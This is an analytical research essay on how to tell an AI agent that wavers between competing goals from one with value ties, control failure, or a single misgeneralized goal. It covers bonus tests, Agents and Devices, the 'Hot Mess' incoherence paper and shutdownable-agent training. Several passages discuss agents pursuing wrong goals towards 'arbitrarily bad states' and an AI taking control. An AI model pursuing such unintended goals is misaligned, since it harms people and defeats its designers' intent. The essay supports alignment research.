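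The best agent's strong adherence suggests that it mostly settled on one goal. That goal matched its instructions, so the result may reflect how well the agent followed instructions more than how it would resolve an even conflict. In the goal-selection study mentioned earlier, GPT-5 chose its own goals and also stayed with them longer than it should have. Neither result shows what the models of late 2026 would do with two goals of equal weight.

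## Tests that separate competing goals, ties and control failure

In the eleven-square corridor, three causes can produce the same wandering. An agent with two constant, equal pulls steps left or right with equal probability on every square. An agent with a discount of 1 does the same if it tosses a coin between moves of equal value, because either reward is then worth 1 from every square. An agent with one firm goal also does this if its motors move it at random regardless of its policy. All three average 25 steps and 12 reversals. Any given path has the same probability under all three causes, so watching more runs would not tell them apart.

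Making the left reward 5% larger separates the three agents. If the first agent's left pull grows by 5%, it steps left 51.2% of the time and finishes at the left end in 56% of runs. The agent that tosses a coin between equal moves finishes at the left end every time, because turning back from square 9 is now worth more than finishing on the right. The agent with broken motors still finishes at each end half the time.

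The coin-tossing agent still wanders with the bonus, because its two moves are still worth the same on squares 1 to 8. Its average run grows from 25 steps to 65 because it no longer accepts the right-hand reward. Someone who timed the runs but ignored where they ended would conclude that the bonus had made the indecision worse.

### Improving one option slightly

Philosophers use a similar change to test whether two options are equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and credits it to Ronald de Sousa, who published a version in 1974. Suppose a career as a corporate lawyer is neither better nor worse than one as a philosopher. An extra $1,000 would make the legal career better than it was. If the two careers were equally good, the extra money would also make the legal career better than the philosophical one. It seems not to, so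 the two careers are not equally good.

Many philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared. Chang argues that some can be, and that they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", besides better, worse and equal. Neither view implies that a person facing such options must dither. *Small amendment arguments* generalises the argument and finds that it need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

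The main objection is that one career may be better without our being able to tell. Chang replies with a choice between coffee and tea. People can know which of two drinks tastes better to them, and someone may find that neither tastes better, even after the tea is made slightly more fragrant. She accepts that some differences, such as an extra grain of sugar, are too small to notice. The objection is harder to answer for a trained agent, because its value estimates can be wrong.

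*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines a lack of preference by behaviour. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. Such an agent is indifferent if any improvement to either option settles the choice, and has a "preferential gap" if some improvement doesn't. *The shutdown problem*, an online essay, illustrates the difference with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. Adding a fourth bill to one envelope settles that choice, but a small rise in salary may not settle a choice between working as an accountant and as a clown.

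For a worked example, suppose options A and B are each worth 0.6, and A+ is A with a 5% bonus. The table shows how often five agents would choose the improved option:

| How the agent chooses | A+ over A | A+ over B | Doubled A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest value, with new errors at each choice (standard deviation 0.05) | 66% | 66% | 100% |
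| At random, in proportion to two pulls | 51% | 51% | 67% |
| On two separate scales, with a coin toss when they disagree | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| At random, whatever the options | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent with two scales rates speed and safety separately. A is faster, B is safer, and the bonus makes A even faster but no safer. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a similar procedure explains various human choices. People first narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then pick among them by a secondary rule that often involves some randomness.

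Comparing A+ with A distinguishes an agent with two scales from an agent with broken controls. Both choose A+ over B half the time, but only the agent with two scales reliably prefers A+ to A.

The test misleads when the errors in the agent's value estimates are larger than the bonus. Here the bonus is 0.03 and the typical error is 0.05, so an agent with a true tie between A and B chooses A+ over B only about 66% of the time. The errors for A and A+ may also be nearly identical, because the options are so similar. These errors then cancel, and the agent almost always chooses A+ over A. Together, these choices look much like incomparability, although they result from estimation errors.

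A larger bonus helps but may not settle the matter, because it can overcome a real gap as well as an error. Chang, for example, allows that enough extra money would make the legal career better. Reducing the errors and repeating the test is more informative. If the errors stay fixed, as in a frozen network, the agent picks the same option every time, so a tie looks like a firm preference.

The agent must also be able to detect the improvement. A frozen policy doesn't receive the reward, so raising the cheese's reward from 10 to 11 would not change where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues came closer to a proper test when they made the walk to the cheese longer, because the network could detect that one option had become worse.

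Thornley and colleagues ran a version of the bonus test in small grid worlds. Their agents could press a button that delayed shutdown, which gave them time to reach a different coin. The reward function gave less reward when an agent repeated a run length, which trained agents to choose the length at random. With one coin worth 1 and the other worth anything from 0.1 to 10, the agents chose the less likely length at least 11% of the time. But the researchers trained new agents for each coin value, so the result doesn't show how an agent would respond to a bonus added after training.

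Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used the same kind of reward to train neural networks on many grid worlds. On grids not used in training, the networks varied the length of their runs and collected about three-quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose. A language model did better on both measures. Training can therefore make an agent choose at random between options and still pursue its choice competently. However, these agents had little opportunity to dither over the length, because the button disappeared once they pressed it.

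### Complications with language models

A language model that has no preference between two options may always choose the one labelled "A". *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o and shows that counting such cases as 50–50 makes it easier to predict a model's other choices. The tester therefore has to present each pair in both orders to tell a tie from a preference.

Asking the model whether it can decide is less reliable. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that didn't settle every comparison. On one task, two models almost never answered "can't decide" when that was correct, although they answered every matched question that had a definite answer.

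The small-improvement argument also assumes that if A+ beats A and A equals B, then A+ beats B. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested a related assumption on seven open models. Suppose a model has one ranking and adds independent noise to each choice. If it chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

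The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should sacrifice, it chose a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A model that switches between several rankings could produce such cycles. If it follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. But it took almost five rankings to describe how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of US cities, where gaps in its knowledge are a likelier cause than rival goals. Chawla and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism.

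Having several rankings doesn't necessarily make a model dither either. It would commit if it picked one ranking at the start of a task and kept it, but it might keep turning back if it picked a new one at every step. Questions about isolated pairs can't distinguish these two cases.

### Removing an influence

If two learned influences compete, removing one should let the agent pursue the other. A control failure should persist after the removal, because the fault lies in carrying out the choice. In the maze network, the mouse headed for the corner when the cheese signal was removed, as expected if the two influences were competing.

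Removing one option also ends a value tie, so the result doesn't distinguish a tie from competing influences. Slightly weakening one side is more informative, because it should settle a tie between accurate value estimates but only shift the odds if the policy blends competing influences. A random change of the same size is a necessary control, as it was in the maze experiments.

### Giving the agent free time to think

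If an agent reverses to gain time to finish a plan, giving it extra thinking steps before its first move should reduce the reversals, though this can't help a network without memory. Thinking steps removed most of the Sokoban network's early cycles. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five such steps in each of 1,000 episodes and found that its plan improved in all of the network's layers.

Extra time doesn't always help. Taufeeque and colleagues found that success fell slightly beyond 16 steps. If extra time does improve success, that doesn't rule out competing influences, because the agent could be using it either to settle a conflict between rival routes or to complete a plan.

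The test is harder to run on a reasoning model, because every extra token is another chance to switch.

### Adding memory or a cost for switching

An agent drawn equally to two targets could toss a coin on square 5 to choose one, store that choice and head for the chosen target until it arrives. It would then take 5 steps instead of 25. Storing a target wouldn't help an agent whose route to that target contains an arrow pointing the wrong way, because it would still turn back at the same square. So if storing the target stops the oscillation, the agent must already have been able to reach it.

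Some remedies make the agent favour its last action instead. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, added a controller to agents in driving simulations and Atari games:

π(a | s, a′) = μ·1[a = a′] + (1 − μ)·π₀(a | s)

Here π₀ is the ordinary policy, a′ is the previous action, and 1[a = a′] equals 1 if the new action is the same and 0 otherwise. The agent repeats its previous action with probability μ and otherwise follows its ordinary policy, which may also repeat it. A trained network sets μ according to the situation and the previous action.

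In the corridor, a fixed inertia of μ = 0.8 would cut the average run of an agent with two equal pulls from 25 steps to 7.2. It would also carry an agent past a wrong arrow on square 3 in 80% of its arrivals from the right. Because inertia helps with both faults, an improvement doesn't show which one the agent has.

The controller reduced switching in all four driving tasks and all four games, while scores stayed about the same. Much of the switching must therefore have been unnecessary. Forcing μ to stay high reduced switching further but lowered the score, because a car sometimes has to change lanes. In one overtaking run, the controller blocked an unhelpful move to the right and later allowed a useful one to the left. Chen and colleagues also proved that some choice of μ makes an agent no less smooth and no less successful, but setting μ to zero satisfies this.

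Their measure was the share of steps on which the action changed, so a car that alternates between steering and accelerating on the way to one destination scores high even though it never switches targets. They suggested several causes, including errors in complex networks, incomplete observations and randomness that training encourages, but their experiments didn't separate these.

A penalty for switching works differently from inertia. A planner that includes the penalty in its calculations will switch only if the alternative looks better by more than the penalty, so ties and small errors should no longer cause switching. A policy that blends the pulls of competing targets without calculating penalties won't respond unless it is retrained. Chen and colleagues tried retraining with a penalty of 0.05 for each change of action. This reduced switching in the overtaking task but backfired at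 an intersection, possibly because rewards there were rare and the penalty distorted what the agents learned.

For language models, it matters whether the remedy makes the model stay with a line of thought or leave it. If a model becomes more accurate when made to continue a thought it had abandoned, as the *SmartSwitch* results suggest at one threshold, the thought was worth pursuing. A looping model instead needs a lower chance of repeating what has failed. Jev needed a useful next step or sub-goal.

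### Changing the temperature or the training

Lowering the temperature should reduce switching caused by random sampling. It should not correct systematic errors, and it may make loops worse because the agent is less likely to sample a way out. Pipis and colleagues found more looping at low temperatures, so random sampling can't have been the main cause of the loops.

Setting the temperature to zero can also separate two agents that get similar results on the bonus test. An agent that samples its choice at a temperature of 0.04 takes a bonus of 0.03 about 68% of the time, almost the same as the agent with noisy value estimates. At temperature zero, the sampling agent takes the bonus every time, while the agent with noisy estimates still misses it about a third of the time.

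Chen and colleagues also found less switching at a lower temperature, but their temperature was a training setting that controls how much an agent is rewarded for acting randomly. Changing it produces a different policy, so the experiment doesn't show how an existing agent would respond.

A better-trained model should make fewer errors, but it may keep a tie that comes from the task itself, as in a chess program that scores quick and slow wins equally. It may also keep two competing influences if training never favored dropping either. The distilled models looped far more than their teacher, which suggests errors in learning. *Utility Engineering* reports that larger models choose more confidently and depend less on the order of the options, so some apparent ties in small models may reflect limited ability. Comparing two models gives weaker evidence than changing one model, because two models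 usually differ in many ways.

### What researchers have tested so far

A dash in this table means that there appears to be no published result.

| Case | Slight bonus | Remove an influence | Thinking time | Memory or switching cost | Temperature | Better-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Partial: a longer walk made cheese less likely | Mouse went to the corner | Can't help without memory | – | – | – |
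| Sokoban network | – | Partial: favouring one route ended a detour | Most early cycles vanished | Cheaper waiting replaced some circling | – | – |
| Chess program | Preference for shorter wins, effect not counted | – | – | – | – | – |
| Models that drop good thoughts | – | – | – | Modest gains from discouraging switches | – | – |
| Distilled models that loop | – | – | – | Avoiding tried paths ended loops in a toy task | Fewer loops when higher | Teacher looped far less |
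| Claude's answer thrashing | – | Source traced but not removed | – | – | – | Rarer in a later model, cause unknown |
| Jev in text games | – | – | – | Blocking repeats helped partly | – | Language models rarely got stuck |
| Driving agents | – | – | – | Inertia helped, a penalty had mixed results | Less switching with less trained-in randomness | – |

In most of these cases, the agent could do better than it did, but only some of the cases involved a second target. The mouse had a second target and Claude had a second answer, but Jev had a single task and the looping students often had no rival goal.

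The empty cells matter because researchers usually ran the test that suited the explanation they had in mind. Mini and colleagues looked for and found separate influences, and Taufeeque and colleagues looked for and found useful delay. This doesn't make either result suspect, but in both cases the remaining reversals could have other causes.

One gap would be easy to fill with the maze network, by subtracting the cheese vector at gradually increasing strengths and calculating the expected number of reversals at each strength. If competition between the two pulls causes reversals, the number should peak where they balance. A narrow peak would suggest a near-tie that a small change can settle, while a broad peak would suggest a policy that blends the pulls.

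## How an undecided agent differs from one with a single wrong goal

An agent that wavers between two targets and one that walks straight to the wrong target may both earn little reward. To separate goal misgeneralization from lost capability, Langosco and colleagues wrote a formal definition that compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first treats the system as an "agent" that acts to maximise some reward function, and the second treats it as a "device" that follows a rule linking inputs to actions, with no mention of a goal.

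*Agents and Devices* distinguishes an agent from a device by whether the system is better described by a goal or by a rule for responding to inputs, since both descriptions can be true of the same system. A thermostat can be described about equally simply by the rule "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" or the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". A network that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal, even if it only reacts to the board without searching ahead, because "it tries to win" replaces an enormous list of numbers.

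### Agent or device

The definition compares the probability of a path τ under each explanation:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the weight an observer gives each candidate before seeing the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward off-distribution and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its paths. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward functions fit best.

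Langosco and colleagues calculated whether policies were better explained as agents or as devices, using a small grid world where any open square could be the goal. When a policy walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, its path was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Another policy had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, and the calculation gave a 93% probability that it was a device.

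An oscillating agent is harder to place. Suppose we watch 20 moves in a long corridor with a target at each end, and compare three explanations. A fixed-goal agent heads for one end throughout but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. A changing-goal agent makes no mistakes but may switch ends after move t with probability 1/(t + 1), the rule from *Agents and Devices*. A device chooses each move from its previous move alone, with unknown probabilities. If every unknown rate is equally likely beforehand, the paths have these probabilities:

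| The 20 moves | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left every time | 1 in 21 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| Ten left, then ten right | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Left and right alternately | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 5 billion billion | 1 in 220 |

A device with the rule "do the opposite of the last move" clearly explains the alternating path better than an agent does. The path with one turn looks like the work of a device if the only alternative is an agent with a fixed goal, as in Langosco and colleagues' grid-world test, but like the work of an agent if goals can change. *Agents and Devices* reports that a system that switches goals still counts as an agent if it switches rarely.

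A bare corridor also makes the device explanation seem plausible, because the rule "keep going the same way" is enough to produce a straight walk. In a winding maze, a device following that rule would soon hit a wall, and an agent that reached either target would be much easier to recognise.

A result of 50% would mean that the observer can't tell whether the system is better described as an agent or as a device, not that it is half of each. The formulas have no category for a system with two goals at once, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that systems made up of several agents don't fit naturally into their framework. They also say that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

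Averaging over paths can also hide differences between runs. Suppose a mouse never wavers within a run, but goes to the cheese in some runs and the corner in others. Each path fits some goal well, so the mouse counts as an agent, although neither destination explains all its runs. An observer would have to check that the same reward function fits every run before concluding that the mouse has a single wrong goal.

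### Does every behaviour have a goal?

One objection would remove the distinction between the two kinds of agent altogether:

1. Any behaviour maximises some reward function.
2. If an agent's behaviour maximises a reward function, that function is the agent's goal.
3. An oscillating agent therefore has a single goal, however odd, and pursues it perfectly.
4. Its designers didn't intend that goal, so off-distribution oscillation is just another case of goal misgeneralization.

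Premise 1 is true if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, because we can then give the agent 1 point for each action it actually takes and 0 for any other. The premise is much less useful if the reward depends only on the agent's current square. With no deadline, an agent that goes left from square 5 on one visit and right on the next can be maximising such a reward only if both moves are worth exactly the same.

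Premise 2 is the weak point. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who accepts premise 1 but points out that not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some reward function isn't enough to make an agent goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's point with a creature that just twitches but still maximises some reward function.

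A natural reply to the objection is that a reward function should count as a goal only if it is simple and predicts what the agent will do in new situations. *Agents and Devices* suggests measuring simplicity by giving a weight of 2^−ℓ to a description that takes ℓ bits. A reward function that lists 20 left-or-right moves needs about 20 bits, so its weight is roughly one in a million, and it does not predict move 21. The rule "do the opposite of the last move" is shorter and predicts every later move.

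A simple but odd goal can sometimes predict an undecided agent's behaviour well. For example, an agent in a corridor may be pulled towards two targets, with each pull fading near its target. It tends to return to the middle wherever it starts, as it would if its goal were to stay near the middle. Removing one target would separate the two explanations, because an agent with that goal would stay in the middle, while the agent with fading pulls would walk to the remaining target. How well a goal predicts behaviour therefore depends on which new situations we try, and the most informative ones change the targets.

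The Sokoban network's pacing passes this kind of test. If its goal is to solve the level in few steps, it makes sense for the network to accept a short delay to avoid a ruinous push. That goal also predicts both changes that Taufeeque and colleagues saw. The network circled less after it was given time to think, and it sometimes waited instead of circling when waiting was penalized less. A goal invented to fit the path, such as "walk in circles early on", would not predict either change.

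The agent formula in *Agents and Devices* models an agent as already knowing the best move and sometimes making a random error. A network that circles while it works out the best move would therefore seem to be making errors, so this useful delay would count as evidence against its having a goal.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the same contrast by asking whether a model that fails a task fails in the same way each time. They gave a fixed model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

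error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. At 0, the model makes the same error every time, as it would if it consistently pursued a wrong goal. At 1, its errors come entirely from inconsistency.

As an illustration, take a question with four options, and write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. Using squared distances between lists, four models would score as follows:

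| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each wrong option a third of the time | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, because the ratio measures the kind of error and not the amount. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a distance based on probabilities instead of squared distance, but they found the same patterns with both.

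Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempted fix passed. On every kind of task, the models' errors were more inconsistent when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder tasks need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer attempts are more inconsistent. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each repair at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were still substantially more inconsistent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a question may have many more answers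 that a long argument can support than a short one can, and that would be a property of the question.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently. On the hardest questions, inconsistency stayed the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a growing share of the error. They interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

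Averaging several answers could reduce the inconsistency. Averaging E answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. At that rate, averaging nine answers from the most accurate model in the table above would cut its variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average its attempts this way.

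### What the split leaves out

Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence" and to what the researchers concluded from it. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a very capable system with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. It also argues that a small network's bias may come from lack of ability, so that bias is poor evidence about whether a powerful system would pursue a wrong goal. In another family of models, Gemma 3, inconsistency fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

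A commenter on the critique added that variation can be the best policy. A good poker player has to vary its play, and a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be less useful. In a reply, the researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They noted that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single transcript are consistent.

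Dithering happens within a single run, so the measure can easily miss it. If a model wavered on every attempt at Claude's triangle problem but always ended on 48, the measure would record pure bias, as it would for a model that wrote 48 at once. An agent trapped between two facing arrows would also fail the same way every time and look as if it were consistently pursuing a wrong goal. A model that wavered but always finished with the right answer would show no error.

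Error-incoherence can also be high without any dithering. If only one end of the corridor is correct, an agent that tosses a coin at the start and walks straight to the chosen end scores 0.5. An agent that wanders under two equal pulls gets the same score, because both agents reach each end half the time. We can therefore learn little about indecision from error-incoherence without also counting how often the agent turns back.

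*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post, argues that a model may make inconsistent errors because it loses track of an instruction it read much earlier, fails to look for information it needs, or weighs conflicting considerations badly. Only the last cause resembles competing influences, and it is probably the rarest, according to the post. To test for the first cause, the post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, which should correct the model if it had lost track. Nobody appears to have run this test on Hägele and colleagues' data, so the ranking is still a guess.

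### Do internal parties merge into one?

An agent with two goals might behave like a committee. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushroom pizza and keeps whichever it has. No single ranking of the two pizzas describes this behaviour. Wentworth instead models the agent as a committee of two "subagents", one wanting pepperoni and the other mushrooms, either of which can veto a swap.

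Wentworth argued that any agent whose preferences contain no cycle can be described as a committee in which every member must agree to a change. Such a committee doesn't waste anything by switching, because its members' vetoes keep it where it is, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth. Waste is certain only if an agent's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because it would then give something up for each swap and end up where it started.

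Suppose two subagents control the corridor agent, and each wants to reach a different end and vetoes any step away from it. The agent then stays on square 5 forever, like Buridan's ass, without oscillating, and neither subagent gets any reward. Both would do better if they agreed to toss a coin and let the winner choose the direction. With a discount of 0.9, each would expect half of 0.59, or about 0.3, instead of 0.

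*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, uses this kind of bargain to argue against the earlier essay. In its example, two people share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

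Before any offers arrive, John and David can agree that each will give up his veto with his own set probability. If they choose the probabilities well, they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents will keep making such agreements until the group acts like a single agent with one complete ranking.

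They presented this as an intuitive argument and listed several gaps. The parties need similar beliefs about which offers will come, and bargaining can break down. The parties also have to plan ahead when they make the agreement, although the simple model assumes that they ignore the future when they trade. A trained network's competing influences can't sign a contract, but training might have the same effect by strengthening whatever settles the conflict. This may have happened in the Sokoban network, where rival routes for a box suppress each other until one wins, although nobody has shown that this is why the suppression developed.

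*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes the claim that an agent must be able to rank all its options to avoid waste. Under its rule, the agent considers whole plans and never chooses one that is worse than another it could have chosen earlier. The essay proves that an agent following this rule avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even if it can't compare some of its options.

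The essay gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water, each five metres away in a different direction. The mule picks one arbitrarily and walks to it. Once it sets off, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it has come to prefer what it picked. A commenter on the essay replies that picking arbitrarily and sticking with the choice just completes the mule's preferences at the first moment.

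This disagreement matters less for dithering than it seems, because in both accounts a competent agent commits once it has picked a plan. The accounts differ over whether the choice shows a lasting preference, and so whether the agent might choose differently next time. An agent that keeps turning back is not competent under either account, unless it gains something by turning back.

### Which is more dangerous?

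Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be worse than lost capability because the agent can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while lost capability risks only accidents due to incompetence. An undecided agent falls between the two because it has the skills to reach a harmful target but doesn't apply them for long enough to get there.

According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the *Hot Mess* researchers, roughly estimates an agent's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that takes 25 steps to cover what a direct walk covers in 5 would apply about a fifth of its capability coherently. Sohl-Dickstein therefore considers risks like industrial accidents more likely than a single AI taking control in pursuit of a wrong goal.

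The formula also implies that an agent ten times as capable but half as coherent is still five times as effective. It does not cover cases where wavering is worse than either choice. In Lamport's example of an undecided driver at a railway crossing, braking early would be safe and accelerating early might be, but doing some of each could get the driver hit.

An undecided agent is also harder to test. If an agent always goes to the wrong target, one run in which the right and wrong targets are in different places will reveal the problem. If it settles on a harmful target in only 1% of runs, 100 test runs will miss the problem 37% of the time. Because the agent usually hesitates, it could also seem too ineffective to cause harm.

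More training may end the hesitation without correcting the goal. Suppose both ends of the corridor give the same reward in training, but the designers want the agent to go left in use. A penalty for each step could teach the agent to commit to one end, but that could be either end. To favour the left, training would have to give that end a higher reward. A memory of the chosen target or a penalty for switching has the same limitation, because each can make an agent more effective at pursuing whichever target it has chosen. A designer who finds an agent wavering between a correct and an incorrect target should therefore train it to prefer the correct one before making it more decisive.

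A single wrong goal is more dangerous than indecision if the harmful target would do great damage and the agent could reach it without help. Inconsistent behaviour could do more harm in total if small mistakes are irreversible or many copies of an agent act at once.

### Do more capable agents pursue one goal?

If agents become more unified as they become more capable, indecision may be a temporary stage before they settle on a single goal, possibly a wrong one. One argument is that an agent that wastes resources switching back and forth between targets gets less of what it wants, so training that rewards results will tend to remove the switching. AI Impacts accepts that any behaviour maximises some reward function but still sees a pressure towards goal-directedness. Several commenters on the *Hot Mess* critique add that AI companies want systems that can finish long projects, which requires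 keeping many steps directed at one result.

This argument assumes that the agent, or whoever trains it, cares mainly about results. An agent that valued the pattern of its own movements would lose nothing by circling. Also, an agent needs a stable goal for each project in order to finish it, but finishing projects need not produce one goal across all of them.

Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model won't automatically pursue a single goal. It produces a sequence of states, and very few possible systems of this kind steadily optimise a fixed goal. Training has to make a model do so, and errors tend to build up over long sequences unless something corrects them. A critique of this argument replies that very few possible systems produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds ones that do. The rarity of optimisers among all possible systems is therefore weak evidence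 about what training will produce.

Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, people, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. But people may judge a person less coherent than a thermostat simply because the thermostat does one thing and the person has many interests, even if the person pursues each of them well.

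One commenter suggests separating two meanings of coherence. Absolute coherence is the ability to direct many actions towards a result, and relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. By this account, Google is more capable than it was with fewer than ten employees, but less coherent in the relative sense. More capable AI agents could similarly finish longer tasks with fewer reversals while still having conflicting goals. The conflict might then affect mainly which task or target they choose, and seldom make them turn back along the way.
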